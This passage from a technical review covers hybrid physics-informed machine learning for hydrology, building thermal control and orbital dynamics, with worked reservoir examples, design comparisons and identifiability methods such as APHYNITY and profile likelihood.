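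The three physical models predicted a median loss of flow of 17% to 25% when potential evapotranspiration was calculated with the Hamon formula, and 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted a loss of 20% with Priestley–Taylor and about the same with Hamon, which suggests that it was responding to temperature and largely ignoring the change in potential evapotranspiration.

Wider training data did not correct the size of the response. The national LSTM, which does not use potential evapotranspiration as an input, still predicted a 25% loss of flow in the Great Lakes basins under warming. To explain this, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US basins with almost the same precipitation. When one basin was 4°C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow on average. The warmer basin also received about 9% more solar radiation, and its potential evapotranspiration was about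 20% higher. Warming a single basin by 4°C without changing the sunlight would raise potential evapotranspiration by only about 11.5%. The network appears to have learned the full difference in flow between warm and cool places, including the effect of extra sunlight, and applied all of it when only the temperature changed.

Temperature here, like insulin in model B, is a sign of something else that affects the outcome. Adding basins helps only if some of them break the link between warmth and sunlight. The wider data did help when the researchers also updated the basins' fixed climate attributes. The regional networks then predicted unrealistic gains in flow in 15% to 40% of basins, while the national LSTM's predictions remained stable. A version of the regional LSTM with a built-in water balance and a limit on evaporation matched the physical models' losses under both formulas.

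These responses cannot yet be checked against measurements because they concern future conditions. Less snow could increase yearly flow by moving runoff into winter, when little water evaporates, although the researchers cite observations that make this unlikely. The physical models are also an imperfect standard, because they agreed that average flow would fall but disagreed about whether low flows would rise or fall. The test therefore provides little evidence about an LSTM's response in dry periods.

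### Heating and cooling a room

Buildings have a similar problem. People heat them in cold weather and cool them in hot weather, so a record of several years may contain no heating in summer. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM to predict a bedroom's temperature over three days. It fitted the training data better than a simple physical model and a hybrid. But when the researchers changed only the heating and cooling power, it predicted a warmer room with cooling than with heating.

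A likely reason is that cooling appears in the records mostly on hot days. A program that used the model to control a building could turn on the cooling to warm a room. The published example covers only one network in one building, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often.

Di Natale and colleagues tested their hybrid in more detail. They took a three-day heating record from outside the training data and ran the hybrid with the full heating, only the first half, only the second half, and none. The predicted temperature dropped below the full-heating prediction as soon as the heating stopped. The gap between the heated and unheated predictions then slowly closed, as it should, because a warmer room loses more heat. The simple physical model behaved similarly. They had no measurements for the altered runs, so they could check the pattern of the response but not its exact size.

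The test mainly illustrates a property the researchers had already proved from the hybrid's equations. Their proof covers heating, cooling, and the temperatures outside and next door, but not sunlight, so an auditor would still have to test the response to a sunny day. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) later extended the design to several connected rooms and reported that it was 17% to 35% more accurate there than other physically consistent methods.

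Unlike hydrologists, building operators can create the missing data by heating or cooling at unusual times. Even short experiments would give an ordinary network some evidence about the effect of heating on a warm day. However, they use energy and make the building less comfortable, and the data would still not cover combinations that the operators did not try.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

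An auditor can also test whether a network applies what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies are enough to predict an orbit. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had organised its predictions around these quantities, which together make up the orbit's state.

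Their method, the inductive bias probe, trains a copy of the network further on a small artificial dataset and examines its predictions for other inputs. They repeated this with 100 datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state. A network that relied on the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This network's predictions often differed for orbits in similar states, and were often similar for orbits whose states differed.

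They also trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

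The result casts doubt on using the network for new physical tasks, but it does not show that the network's orbit forecasts respond wrongly to changed conditions. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses without knowing about gravitational force, and a network could likewise predict orbits without representing that force. The further training also changes the network, so its errors on forces are only indirect evidence about how the original network predicts positions.

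*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own learned vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, which was too inaccurate for calculating distances and forces. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to its own errors.

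They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. This makes sense because, for a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

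x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The two past positions supply the first two terms, so the network has to work out the third, which is proportional to the force. With a long record, it can fit an ellipse and extend the curve.

The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long forecasts because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. Someone choosing between the networks by forecast accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents force less precisely. The experiment was simpler than the original, with one planet at a time and the same central mass throughout. It also relied on linear probes, which do not establish how a forecast will respond to changed conditions.

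Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. An intervention test could check this by giving the planet a sudden push partway through the record. If the central mass is known, two positions after the push are enough to determine the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would probably mix the old orbit with the new one until the positions from before the push had dropped out of its window.

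## Where to put the physics: the main hybrid designs

A network trained only on past records can get the effect of an insulin dose or a warmer climate wrong, because the records often do not determine that effect. Building known equations into the model is one way to supply the missing information. The five main ways of doing this differ in how firmly the equations constrain the forecast. They range from a design in which the network can make no use of the physical model to one in which the built-in rule holds for any choice of weights, although that rule may cover only one property, such as the water balance.

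The one-reservoir model makes the designs easy to compare. Its equations are dS/dt = P − ET − Q and Q = S/k. On the example day, S = 100 mm, P = 5, ET = 2 and k = 20 days.

### A physical model's output as an input

The simplest hybrid runs a physical model first and gives its simulated flow to a network along with the weather:

Q̂ₜ = N(weather up to day t, Q_phys up to day t)

The modeller calibrates the physical model in the usual way, saves its simulated flows and trains the network N on them to predict the measured flow. Training needs no derivatives of the physical model, so the modeller can use old code without rewriting it. In a common variant, the network predicts only the physical model's error, and the forecast is Q_phys + N.

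Users can look up storage and evapotranspiration in the physical model, but those values correspond to Q_phys, not to the final forecast. If the physical model releases 5 mm from its store and the network raises the forecast to 8 mm, the extra 3 mm is not subtracted from any store. The network is also as hard to interpret as any LSTM.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models*, cite two results that show how much such a network can take over from the physical model. Jiang and colleagues attached a convolutional network to a conceptual model and raised the median NSE from 0.48 to 0.71 across 591 US basins. Frame and colleagues found that an LSTM correcting a hydrological model did no better than an LSTM alone, apparently because the simulated flow added little information to the weather data.

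This design suits an agency that has a trusted simulator, wants better forecasts from it and does not need to explain them. It makes most sense when the simulator contains information that the network lacks, such as planned dam releases. An auditor can check whether the network uses the simulator by swapping in simulated flows from another year and seeing how much the forecasts change.

### A penalty for breaking an equation

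In the second design, the network itself outputs the physical quantities, and training penalises outputs that violate an equation. People usually call this a physics-informed neural network. Doumèche (2025), in *Physics-informed machine learning*, describes the task as estimating an unknown function f* from noisy measurements Y = f*(X) + ε, given that D(f*) = 0, where D expresses the physics and the equation may hold only approximately.

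For the reservoir, the network takes in the weather and outputs a storage Ŝ and a flow Q̂ for each day. Training minimises

mean of (Q̂ₜ − Q_obs,ₜ)² + λ₁ × mean of (Ŝₜ₊₁ − Ŝₜ − Pₜ + ETₜ + Q̂ₜ)² + λ₂ × mean of (Q̂ₜ − Ŝₜ/k)²

The first term is the forecast error, the second is the error in the water balance, and the third is the departure from Q = S/k. The modeller chooses λ₁ and λ₂ and can fix k or let training adjust it.

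Suppose the network outputs storages of 100 and then 99 mm, with a flow of 5 mm. The balance requires a second storage of 98 mm, so the network has added 1 mm of water that the balance can't account for. With λ₁ = 0.1, this adds 0.1 to that day's loss, but the total loss still falls if the violation reduces the squared flow error by more than 0.1. A larger λ₁ makes such violations smaller. But Doumèche notes that adding physics usually increases the computation needed for training and often makes the optimisation less effective.

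The penalty also applies only to the conditions used in training, so nothing enforces the balance during a later, more extreme storm. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* similarly cautions that penalizing violations of energy conservation in water-temperature models does not guarantee that an LSTM learns physical relations.

Ŝ has a name and a unit, but its meaning depends entirely on the penalties. Without the third term, adding 500 mm to every storage value would leave the loss unchanged, because the water balance involves only differences in storage. How the model computes Ŝ and Q̂ from the weather remains opaque.

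The best-known version, by Raissi and colleagues (2019), takes time and position as inputs instead of weather. It differentiates the network's output with respect to those inputs and substitutes the derivatives into the equation. Each trained network represents one solution, such as the spread of heat through one wall under one set of conditions, and typically needs retraining for another. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) add in *MC-LSTM* that this approach requires exact knowledge of the governing equations.

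A penalty is reasonable when the physics is approximate or too loose to write as a simulator. Doumèche's example is the rule that electricity demand falls when the price rises, other things being equal. The auditor should measure violations of the physics on test data, including extreme periods, because the training loss does not measure them.

### A network that sets the parameters

The third design runs the physical equations exactly and leaves only their parameters to the network:

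kₜ = N(weather up to day t, basin attributes)

Qₜ = Sₜ/kₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Pₜ − ETₜ − Qₜ

Feng and colleagues built the best-known example from HBV, a conceptual model with five stores: solid snow, liquid water in the snow, soil water, and an upper and a lower underground store. In their version, two equations control what happens to water in the soil:

P_eff = min((S_soil/FC)^β, 1) × (rain + snowmelt)

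ET = min((S_soil/(FC × LP))^γ, 1) × PET

P_eff is the water that passes through the soil towards the river, FC is the soil's capacity, and PET is potential evapotranspiration. LP is the fraction of capacity at which evapotranspiration reaches PET. If the soil is half full, a quarter of a 20 mm storm (5 mm) passes through when β = 2, and half (10 mm) when β = 1.

An LSTM takes precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration and 35 basin attributes, and outputs the parameters. Feng and colleagues trained one LSTM for all 671 US basins on 15 years of data and tested it on the next 15. The loss compares only simulated and measured river flow. It gives three-quarters of the weight to the ordinary error and a quarter to a version that emphasises low flows.

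| Model | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| Original HBV equations, parameters set by a network | 0.628 |
| Modified HBV, static parameters | 0.694 |
| Modified HBV, β and γ changing daily | 0.715 |
| LSTM alone | 0.72 |

Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) explain in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* that the modified model runs 16 copies of HBV in parallel, each with its own stores and parameters, and averages their storages and flows. Each copy has 13 parameters, so the network must set 208 values for a basin, plus two for the delay before water reaches the gauge. The copies are meant to represent different parts of a basin, but the training doesn't tie any copy to a particular hillslope.

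Averaging preserves the water balance, because the average of 16 correct balances is also correct. But it changes what the parameters mean, because no single k describes the whole basin. Suppose two reservoirs each hold 100 mm, one with k = 10 and the other with k = 40. On average they hold 100 mm and release 6.25 mm a day, like a single reservoir with k = 16. After 30 dry days the fast reservoir is almost empty, and the pair drains like a single reservoir with k = 31, even though neither reservoir's k has changed.

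Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, argues that most of the improvement over ordinary HBV comes from this mixture. Xia cites Poudel and Steinschneider, who found a median NSE of 0.71 for 16 copies with static parameters and 0.63 for one copy. The hybrid's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the HBV equations describe a whole basin.

Letting β and γ change daily added only about 0.02. The learned β was highest in October and lowest in March or April, so the same soil moisture produced more runoff in spring. Feng and colleagues suggest that β was standing in for deep groundwater, which has no effect on fast runoff in HBV, or for the seasonal growth of plants. They warn against making many parameters dynamic, because the model could then become a variant of the LSTM. They think groundwater drainage rates should stay fixed.

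Even "static" parameters may depend on the weather. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) uses the LSTM's output on the last day of the record as the static values for the whole run. An auditor who warms the weather record should therefore check whether the soil's capacity has changed too.

Users can read every store and flow, including variables the model was not trained to predict, such as evapotranspiration. In the version with daily β and γ, evapotranspiration had a median correlation of 0.85 with a satellite-based estimate, though that estimate is also a model output. How the LSTM chooses the parameters is opaque, but its influence is limited. Feng, Beck and colleagues point out that the LSTM can affect groundwater flow only through the parameters, and that any change that raises long-run evapotranspiration must lower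 river flow. The design is a good choice when experts trust the structure of a physical model, records exist for many sites, and users need the internal quantities as well as the forecast.

### Training through a simulator

To train the network in this design, the computer has to work out how each weight w affects the flow error L through the physical model. For a static k, the chain rule gives

dL/dw = Σₜ (∂L/∂Qₜ) × (dQₜ/dk) × (dk/dw)

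The first factor comes from the error score and the last from the network. The middle one comes from the simulator and includes its memory, because k affects today's outflow both directly and through the water that earlier outflows left behind:

dQₜ/dk = (1/k) × dSₜ/dk − Sₜ/k²

dSₜ₊₁/dk = (1 − 1/k) × dSₜ/dk + Sₜ/k²

On the first example day the storage is given, so dS/dk = 0 and dQ/dk = −0.25. A slower reservoir keeps more water, so on the second day dS/dk = 0.25 and dQ/dk = 0.0125 − 0.245 = −0.2325. If the weather stays the same until the storage settles at 60 mm, the two terms of dQ/dk reach +0.15 and −0.15 and cancel. The flow then no longer depends on k, so data from that period provide no information about k.

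Modellers write the physical model in software such as PyTorch, which records each operation during the forward run and computes these slopes automatically by applying the chain rule backwards. The slopes can still become zero at thresholds. When the soil in HBV is full, the factor min((S_soil/FC)^β, 1) equals 1, and a small change in β has no effect.

Errors in the simulator's arithmetic also matter, because training can hide them by distorting the parameters. Suppose a real reservoir drains continuously with k = 2 days, but the model removes water once a day using Q = S/k. In dry weather the model reproduces the daily flows perfectly if k = 2.54 days, which is 27% too high.

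Song, Knoben and colleagues, in *When ancient numerical demons meet physics-informed machine learning*, studied this problem in the HBV hybrid. The earlier version handles the processes one after another, so evapotranspiration can take water before the model calculates runoff, or the reverse. They instead solved for all the end-of-day storages together. For the reservoir, this means finding the S_new that satisfies

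F = S_new − S_old − P + ET + S_new/k = 0

The answer is 103/1.05 = 98.10 mm. HBV's equations are nonlinear, so the computer has to approach the answer in repeated steps. Recording all of them would use too much memory and could make the slopes fade to almost nothing. Song and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the solved equation, which gives

dS_new/dk = −(∂F/∂k) / (∂F/∂S_new)

with S_old held fixed. In the example this is 0.245/1.05 = 0.23 mm per day of k, however many steps the solver took.

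With the new solver, the error in low flows fell from 0.074 to 0.048 mm per day. Across basins, the correlation between the simulated share of groundwater-fed flow and an independent estimate rose from 0.76 to 0.83. However, the new version also let the soil's capacity change daily, so the solver may not account for all of the improvement. The new version corrected some distorted parameters but left their geographical pattern much the same.

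### A network in place of one term

The fourth design replaces an uncertain part of a differential equation with a network. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, write one common form as

dx/dt = f_mech(x, θ_mech) + f_net(x, θ_net)

where f_mech contains the known terms and f_net is a network. Training fits the physical parameters θ_mech and the network's weights θ_net together. For the reservoir, a small network g can replace the rule Q = S/k:

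dS/dt = P − ET − g(S)

Q = g(S)

The water balance still holds because g appears in both equations, so whatever leaves the store enters the river. If the modeller instead kept Q = S/k and added g(S) only to the storage equation, the balance would break, and g = 1 would create 1 mm of water a day.

Xia gives a general rule for avoiding this error, which is to apply every correction to a flow between stores rather than to a store itself. In matrix form,

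dx/dt = Bq + p − e − o + j

Here x holds the storages and q holds the internal flows. The terms p, e, o and j are precipitation, evaporation, outflow to the river and other exchanges across the basin's boundary. Each column of B has −1 for the store that loses water and +1 for the store that gains it. Each column sums to zero, so the internal flows conserve water whatever formula or network computes q.

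If g has one input, a user can plot it and see the entire learned law, including whether outflow rises with storage and whether it stays near zero until the store reaches some threshold. If g also takes in temperature, season and last month's rain, no single curve describes it and it becomes much harder to interpret. Storage is also unmeasured, so adding 50 mm to every S and shifting the curve to match would give the same flows.

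Feng and colleagues tested a version of this design in HBV. To limit the model's flexibility, they replaced only the formula for P_eff, using a network that received the soil's capacity, β, soil moisture, relative soil moisture, and the day's rain and snowmelt. Because their model runs in daily steps, the network learned the effect of a whole day and would need retraining for hourly forecasts. A network inside the differential equation can in principle work with any step length.

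Training uses the same derivatives through the simulator, but it can be harder. Schmid and colleagues warn that the physical parameters and network weights can be correlated and a training run can stop at a poor solution. They propose training many copies from different starting values and keeping those whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. If g differs among these copies, the data do not determine it. This design is most useful when scientists know the stores and flows but want to learn one missing law.

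The three versions of the reservoir compare as follows:

| | Penalty | Network sets k | Network replaces Q = S/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Ŝ and Q̂ | k | g(S), the outflow for a given storage |
| Water balance | Approximate | Exact | Exact |
| Outflow rule | Approximately S/k | Exactly S/k, with a learned k | Learned |
| What a user can read | Ŝ, after checking the violations | S, Q and k | S, Q and the curve g |
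| What stays opaque | The path from weather to Ŝ and Q̂ | The choice of k | g, if it has many inputs |

Keeping the equation Q = S/k but letting a network vary k daily can constrain a model less than replacing the equation with a learned function g(S). If k can range from 10 to 60 days, a store of 100 mm can release anything from 1.7 to 10 mm a day, whereas g(S) always releases the same amount from that store. The strength of the constraint depends on how much the network can change from day to day, so an auditor should check the network's inputs and permitted ranges as well as the equations around it.

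### Networks that conserve mass

The last group of designs builds a rule into the network's own structure. Hoedt and colleagues modified the LSTM so that its memory cells hold amounts of water. One input, precipitation x, is the mass, and the other inputs only control where it goes. Each day the network computes

m = R cₜ₋₁ + i x

hₜ = o ⊙ m

cₜ = (1 − o) ⊙ m

The vector i divides the new water among the cells, and its entries sum to 1. The matrix R moves stored water between cells, and each of its columns sums to 1. The output gate o then sets the fraction of each cell's water that leaves.

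Suppose two cells hold 60 and 40 mm of water, R moves a tenth of the first cell's water to the second, and 10 mm of rain adds 7 mm to the first and 3 mm to the second. The cells then hold 61 and 49 mm. If o releases 10% of the first and 2% of the second, 7.08 mm leaves and 102.92 mm stays, which adds up to the initial 100 mm plus the rain. Hoedt and colleagues prove that water is conserved in this way at every step, whatever the weights. Training is the same as for an ordinary LSTM.

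The rule guarantees that the total is right but does not determine where the water is. Each cell's contents are measured in millimetres but not labelled, so the 54.9 mm in the first could be snow, soil moisture or a mixture. According to *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021), river flow is the sum of the outputs of all cells but one. The remaining cell takes water that never reaches the gauge, which could represent evapotranspiration, groundwater leaving the basin or a correction for overestimated rainfall. The gates that move the water are ordinary network layers.

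Hoedt and colleagues looked for physical meaning in the trained cells. In one basin, the sum of four cells correlated at 0.8 or higher with the snowpack simulated by an established snow model, although the network had received no snow data. A probe can find similar relationships in an ordinary LSTM, but here the cell values represent amounts of water. Hoedt and colleagues suggest using soil moisture or groundwater measurements to tie a particular cell to a known quantity, which would make the model easier to interpret.

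On 447 US basins, an ensemble of these networks had a median NSE of 0.744, while ordinary LSTMs had 0.763. The ensemble underestimated the highest flows slightly less, by a median of 14.7% compared with 15.7%.

Exact conservation can be harmful if the measurements do not balance. The extra cell can discard rain that was recorded but never fell, but the network cannot add snow that the gauges missed. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the balance at each store, which is reasonable to enforce, and the balance of the whole basin, which available data usually cannot confirm. It cites a one-store model whose low-flow predictions improved when its developers added a gate that relaxed conservation. A mass-conserving network is a good choice when the inputs are reliable and users care about totals,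 but not when they need to know how much water is in the soil.

### Hamiltonian networks

A Hamiltonian network applies a similar idea to energy. Its network takes in position q and momentum p and outputs a single number H, the energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, H = p²/2 + q²/2, so dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. During training, a solver integrates these equations from a known starting point, and the loss penalizes differences between the computed and measured paths. H stays constant along every computed path because the two terms in dH/dt cancel.

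The predicted path conserves the energy the network has learned, which may differ from the true energy. Suppose the network underestimates the spring's stiffness and learns H = p²/2 + 0.45q². If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, the learned energy stays at 0.45. The true energy starts at 0.5 but is 0.45 when the predicted path passes through q = 0.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, asked which part of this structure makes the networks forecast well. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which learn dq/dt and dp/dt directly. On simulated pendulums, the Hamiltonian networks were more accurate in forecasts 20 times the training length. But at a given level of forecast error, they conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs, and the energy error grew with time in both.

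They next tested symplecticity, a geometric property of Hamiltonian motion that preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. Adding a penalty to make neural ODEs symplectic brought no real benefit. What helped was second-order structure:

dq/dt = v

dv/dt = A(q, v)

Here the network learns only the acceleration A and does not have to learn that velocity is the rate of change of position. Neural ODEs with this change came close to the performance of the Hamiltonian networks and matched it on many systems. A gap remained mainly for chains of pendulums described by angles, where the energy is a much simpler function to learn than the acceleration.

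Second-order structure also applies when friction or a motor changes the energy. On simulated walking and hopping robots, models with this structure were much more accurate than the alternatives, and Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs. On two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, plain neural ODEs outperformed both the second-order models and the Hamiltonian networks.

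These results show that a hybrid's accuracy may not come from the law it is named after. A developer can find which built-in properties help by removing them one at a time, as Gruver and colleagues did. A Hamiltonian network mainly suits closed mechanical systems, especially those with awkward coordinates. Its energy function is easier to interpret if separate networks compute the kinetic and potential parts, as in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023), because a user can then read each part and not just the total.

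### Guaranteeing the direction of a response

Other architectures guarantee that an output moves the right way when an input changes. A simple model of a room's temperature T could be

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + f(sunlight, time) + a uₜ − b(Tₜ − T_out)

where u is the heating power, f is a network, a is positive and b is between 0 and 1. The modeller can keep a positive by training an unrestricted number r and setting a = eʳ. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, one extra unit of heating raises the temperature by 0.5°C at the next step, 0.45°C at the one after and 0.405°C at the third. The network f cannot reverse this, because neither the heating nor the room temperature is among its inputs. If f also received the room temperature, later responses could have the wrong sign. Di Natale and colleagues' building model relies on the same kind of separation.

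A monotone network is more flexible. In a simple version, the weights on every path from the chosen input are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, so raising that input cannot lower the output. Xia lists similar rules: water flows from higher to lower potential, and evapotranspiration stays between zero and the atmospheric demand. A network can set the rates within these limits.

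In the room model, a user can read a and b directly, while f stays opaque. The design suits control problems in which a reversed response would be dangerous, but it guarantees only the direction of the response. For the patient who always takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, a rule that insulin never raises glucose would exclude model B, which predicts a rise after a dose without food. It would still allow model C, in which insulin has no effect. To get the size of the response right, the modeller needs a trusted value for the effect of insulin or records in which doses and meals vary separately.

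## Keeping the neural part from absorbing the physics

When training fits a physical parameter and a neural network together, the network can often cancel an error in the parameter. The forecasts stay accurate, but the parameter no longer describes the real system. This is a form of compensation, in which the neural part hides errors in the physical part. It can happen even with a store of water that receives no rain and drains at a fixed rate:

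dx/dt = −0.5x

Here x is the amount of water and the rate is 0.5 per day, which corresponds to k = 2 days. A modeller who doesn't know the rate, and who suspects that some process is missing, might fit

dx/dt = −θx + N(x)

where θ is the physical parameter and N is a network. If N(x) = (θ − 0.5)x, the right-hand side equals −0.5x whatever θ is, so every θ fits perfectly.

| θ | Learned N(x) | Physical part at x = 10 | Network at x = 10 | Total |
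|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3x | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.9 | +0.4x | −9 | +4 | −5 |

These models make the same forecast from any starting level, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But θ = 0.2 implies a storage constant of 5 days, while θ = 0.9 implies 1.1 days. The models also give different predictions if an engineer partly closes the outlet. If this halves the drainage, the true loss falls to 0.25x per day, but halving θ gives a loss of 0.4x in the model with θ = 0.2 and 0.05x in the model with θ = 0.9.

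*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) proves that in any model of a single quantity that adds an unknown function of that quantity to a known term with an unknown parameter, the data determine only the sum. In principle, such a hybrid is equivalent to a network that learns the whole right-hand side of the equation, so the physics contributes no information.

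### Which unknowns the data can determine

A parameter or function is identifiable if only one version of it fits the data. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025, since revised), Loman and Baker distinguish parametric identifiability, which concerns physical parameters such as θ, from functional identifiability, which concerns learned functions such as N. They also distinguish the learned function from the network's weights. The weights do not have to be unique for the function to be identifiable, because swapping two neurons changes the list of weights but not the function.

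The other distinction is between structural and practical identifiability. An unknown is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited measurements would determine it, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy measurements at hand determine it well enough. In the drainage example, neither θ nor N is structurally identifiable, so measuring x more often or more accurately would not help.

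A second equation can remove the problem. Loman and colleagues analyse two substances that promote each other's production and decay at the same rate r:

dX/dt = f(Y) − rX

dY/dt = X − rY

Suppose that the modeller measures only Y. The second equation gives X = Y′ + rY, where Y′ is the rate of change of Y. Substituting this into the first gives

Y″ + 2rY′ + r²Y = f(Y)

A change in f can cancel a change in r²Y, because both depend only on Y, but not a change in 2rY′, because Y can pass through the same value at different speeds. The data therefore determine r, and then f.

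If the two substances decay at different rates, r and s, measurements of Y determine only r + s and the combination f(Y) − rsY. For example, rates of 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.06Y added to f fit exactly as well as rates of 0.8 and 0.3 with the original f. Measuring X instead determines both rates and f, provided that f is not a straight line and meets some mild conditions. Knowing the starting values of both substances also determines both rates and f. A modeller can use this algebra to decide what to measure before collecting data.

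Another of their examples has the same form as the reservoir with a learned outflow. When nobody measures the reservoir's storage, the learned outflow curve can shift sideways, but knowing the initial storage fixes the curve's position.

### Making the network as small as possible

The usual remedy is to choose, among all the combinations that fit, the one with the smallest network output. In the drainage example, N is zero only at θ = 0.5, so this rule finds the right answer. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, turned the rule into a training method called APHYNITY:

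minimise ‖N‖ subject to dx/dt = F_phys(x) + N(x) on all the data

Here ‖N‖ is the root-mean-square size of the network's output over the training data, up to a constant factor. The method minimises ‖N‖ + λ × (forecast error) and raises λ after each round by an amount proportional to the remaining error. It computes the forecast error by running the equations forward from a known starting state, so it doesn't need to estimate rates of change from widely spaced measurements.

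Yin and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if every function has a single closest match in the set of possible physical models. This condition holds, for example, when the physical part is a weighted sum of fixed terms. Under this condition, the solution's physical part is the model closest to the true dynamics, which is what a modeller would get by fitting the physics alone to perfectly measured rates of change.

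The closest physical model can still have the wrong parameter. Suppose that the true equation is

dx/dt = −0.5x − 0.1x³

and that the data cover x evenly from 0 to 1. For an exact fit, the network must equal (θ − 0.5)x − 0.1x³. Setting the derivative of its mean square to zero gives

(θ − 0.5) × mean of x² = 0.1 × mean of x⁴

The means are 1/3 and 1/5, so θ − 0.5 = 0.06 and θ = 0.56. This answer is unique but wrong, since the true value is 0.5. At that value, the network's mean square would be about six times larger, because −θx can approximate part of the cubic term. The answer also depends on the data. If x ranged from 0 to 2, the same rule would give θ = 0.74 for the same physical system.

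The rule recovers the true parameter when the missing term is uncorrelated with the physical term over the data. A lightly damped pendulum comes close to this, because friction depends on velocity and the pendulum passes through each angle in both directions. Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known parameters. The table gives the average error in the parameters:

| System | Physics alone | Physics and network, no size penalty | APHYNITY |
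|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion, reactions missing | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Wave, damping missing | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Pendulum, friction missing | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Reaction and diffusion, nothing missing | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Pendulum, nothing missing | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39% instead of 8.4% for the first system.) When a term was missing, most of the improvement came from adding a network, with or without the size penalty. The penalty mattered most when the physics was already complete. Without the penalty, the network raised the parameter error in the reaction–diffusion system from 0.17% to 25.4%. These tests are easier than modeling river flow because the method received measurements of every variable in the model.

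### Profile likelihood

The size penalty always produces an answer, so an auditor needs a separate way to find out how far the data determine it. Profile likelihood does this for one physical parameter at a time:

1. Fix θ at one value, such as 0.2.
2. Refit everything else, including all the network's weights, and record the best log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model.
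3. Repeat this for a range of values of θ and subtract the highest log-likelihood from each result.
4. Keep the values of θ that score above −1.92. They form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

In the drainage example, every θ scores 0. A flat profile like this indicates a structural problem. A broad plateau that eventually falls means the data are too few or too noisy, and a narrow peak means the data constrain the parameter well.

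The auditor should leave any size penalty out of this calculation. With the penalty, the profile in the cubic example would peak at 0.56, although every θ fits the data equally well. The network's limits can also distort a profile. Loman and Baker studied a model with the same structural fault as the drainage example and found an upper limit on the decay rate. They attribute this limit to their small network, which probably couldn't produce the steep functions that higher rates would require.

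A rigid formula can bias a parameter just as a flexible network can. In another of their tests, on a simulated epidemic, a standard but incorrect formula for infection fitted the number of infected people well but predicted too large an outbreak. The resulting profile for the recovery rate was narrow but centred on the wrong value, although the bias was fairly small. Replacing the formula with a network gave a slightly wider profile that was consistent with the true rate.

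### Comparing many trained copies

For a learned function, Loman and Baker train many copies of the hybrid, much as Schmid and colleagues proposed. They typically keep 100 to 200 copies that fit well, plot the learned functions over the range of the data, and summarise the spread by the average distance between pairs of curves. Because their data were artificial, they could keep the copies that fitted at least as well as the true model. With real data, a modeller could instead keep those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best, which gave similar results in their tests.

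Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because training may have missed other functions that also fit. Suppose the network in the drainage example is N(x) = wx and every copy starts at θ = 1 and w = 0. The fit depends only on θ − w, so each training step lowers θ and raises w by the same amount. Training stops when the difference reaches 0.5, at θ = 0.75 and w = 0.25. All the copies reach the same wrong value of θ because they started from the same values.

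Loman and Baker found a similar case in the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a gene whose product represses it. For some versions of the model, every copy gave nearly the same curve, but the curves missed the true function at low concentrations. They varied the starting values of the physical parameters, which makes false agreement less likely. Varying the network's size and type would also help.

### How much a network costs

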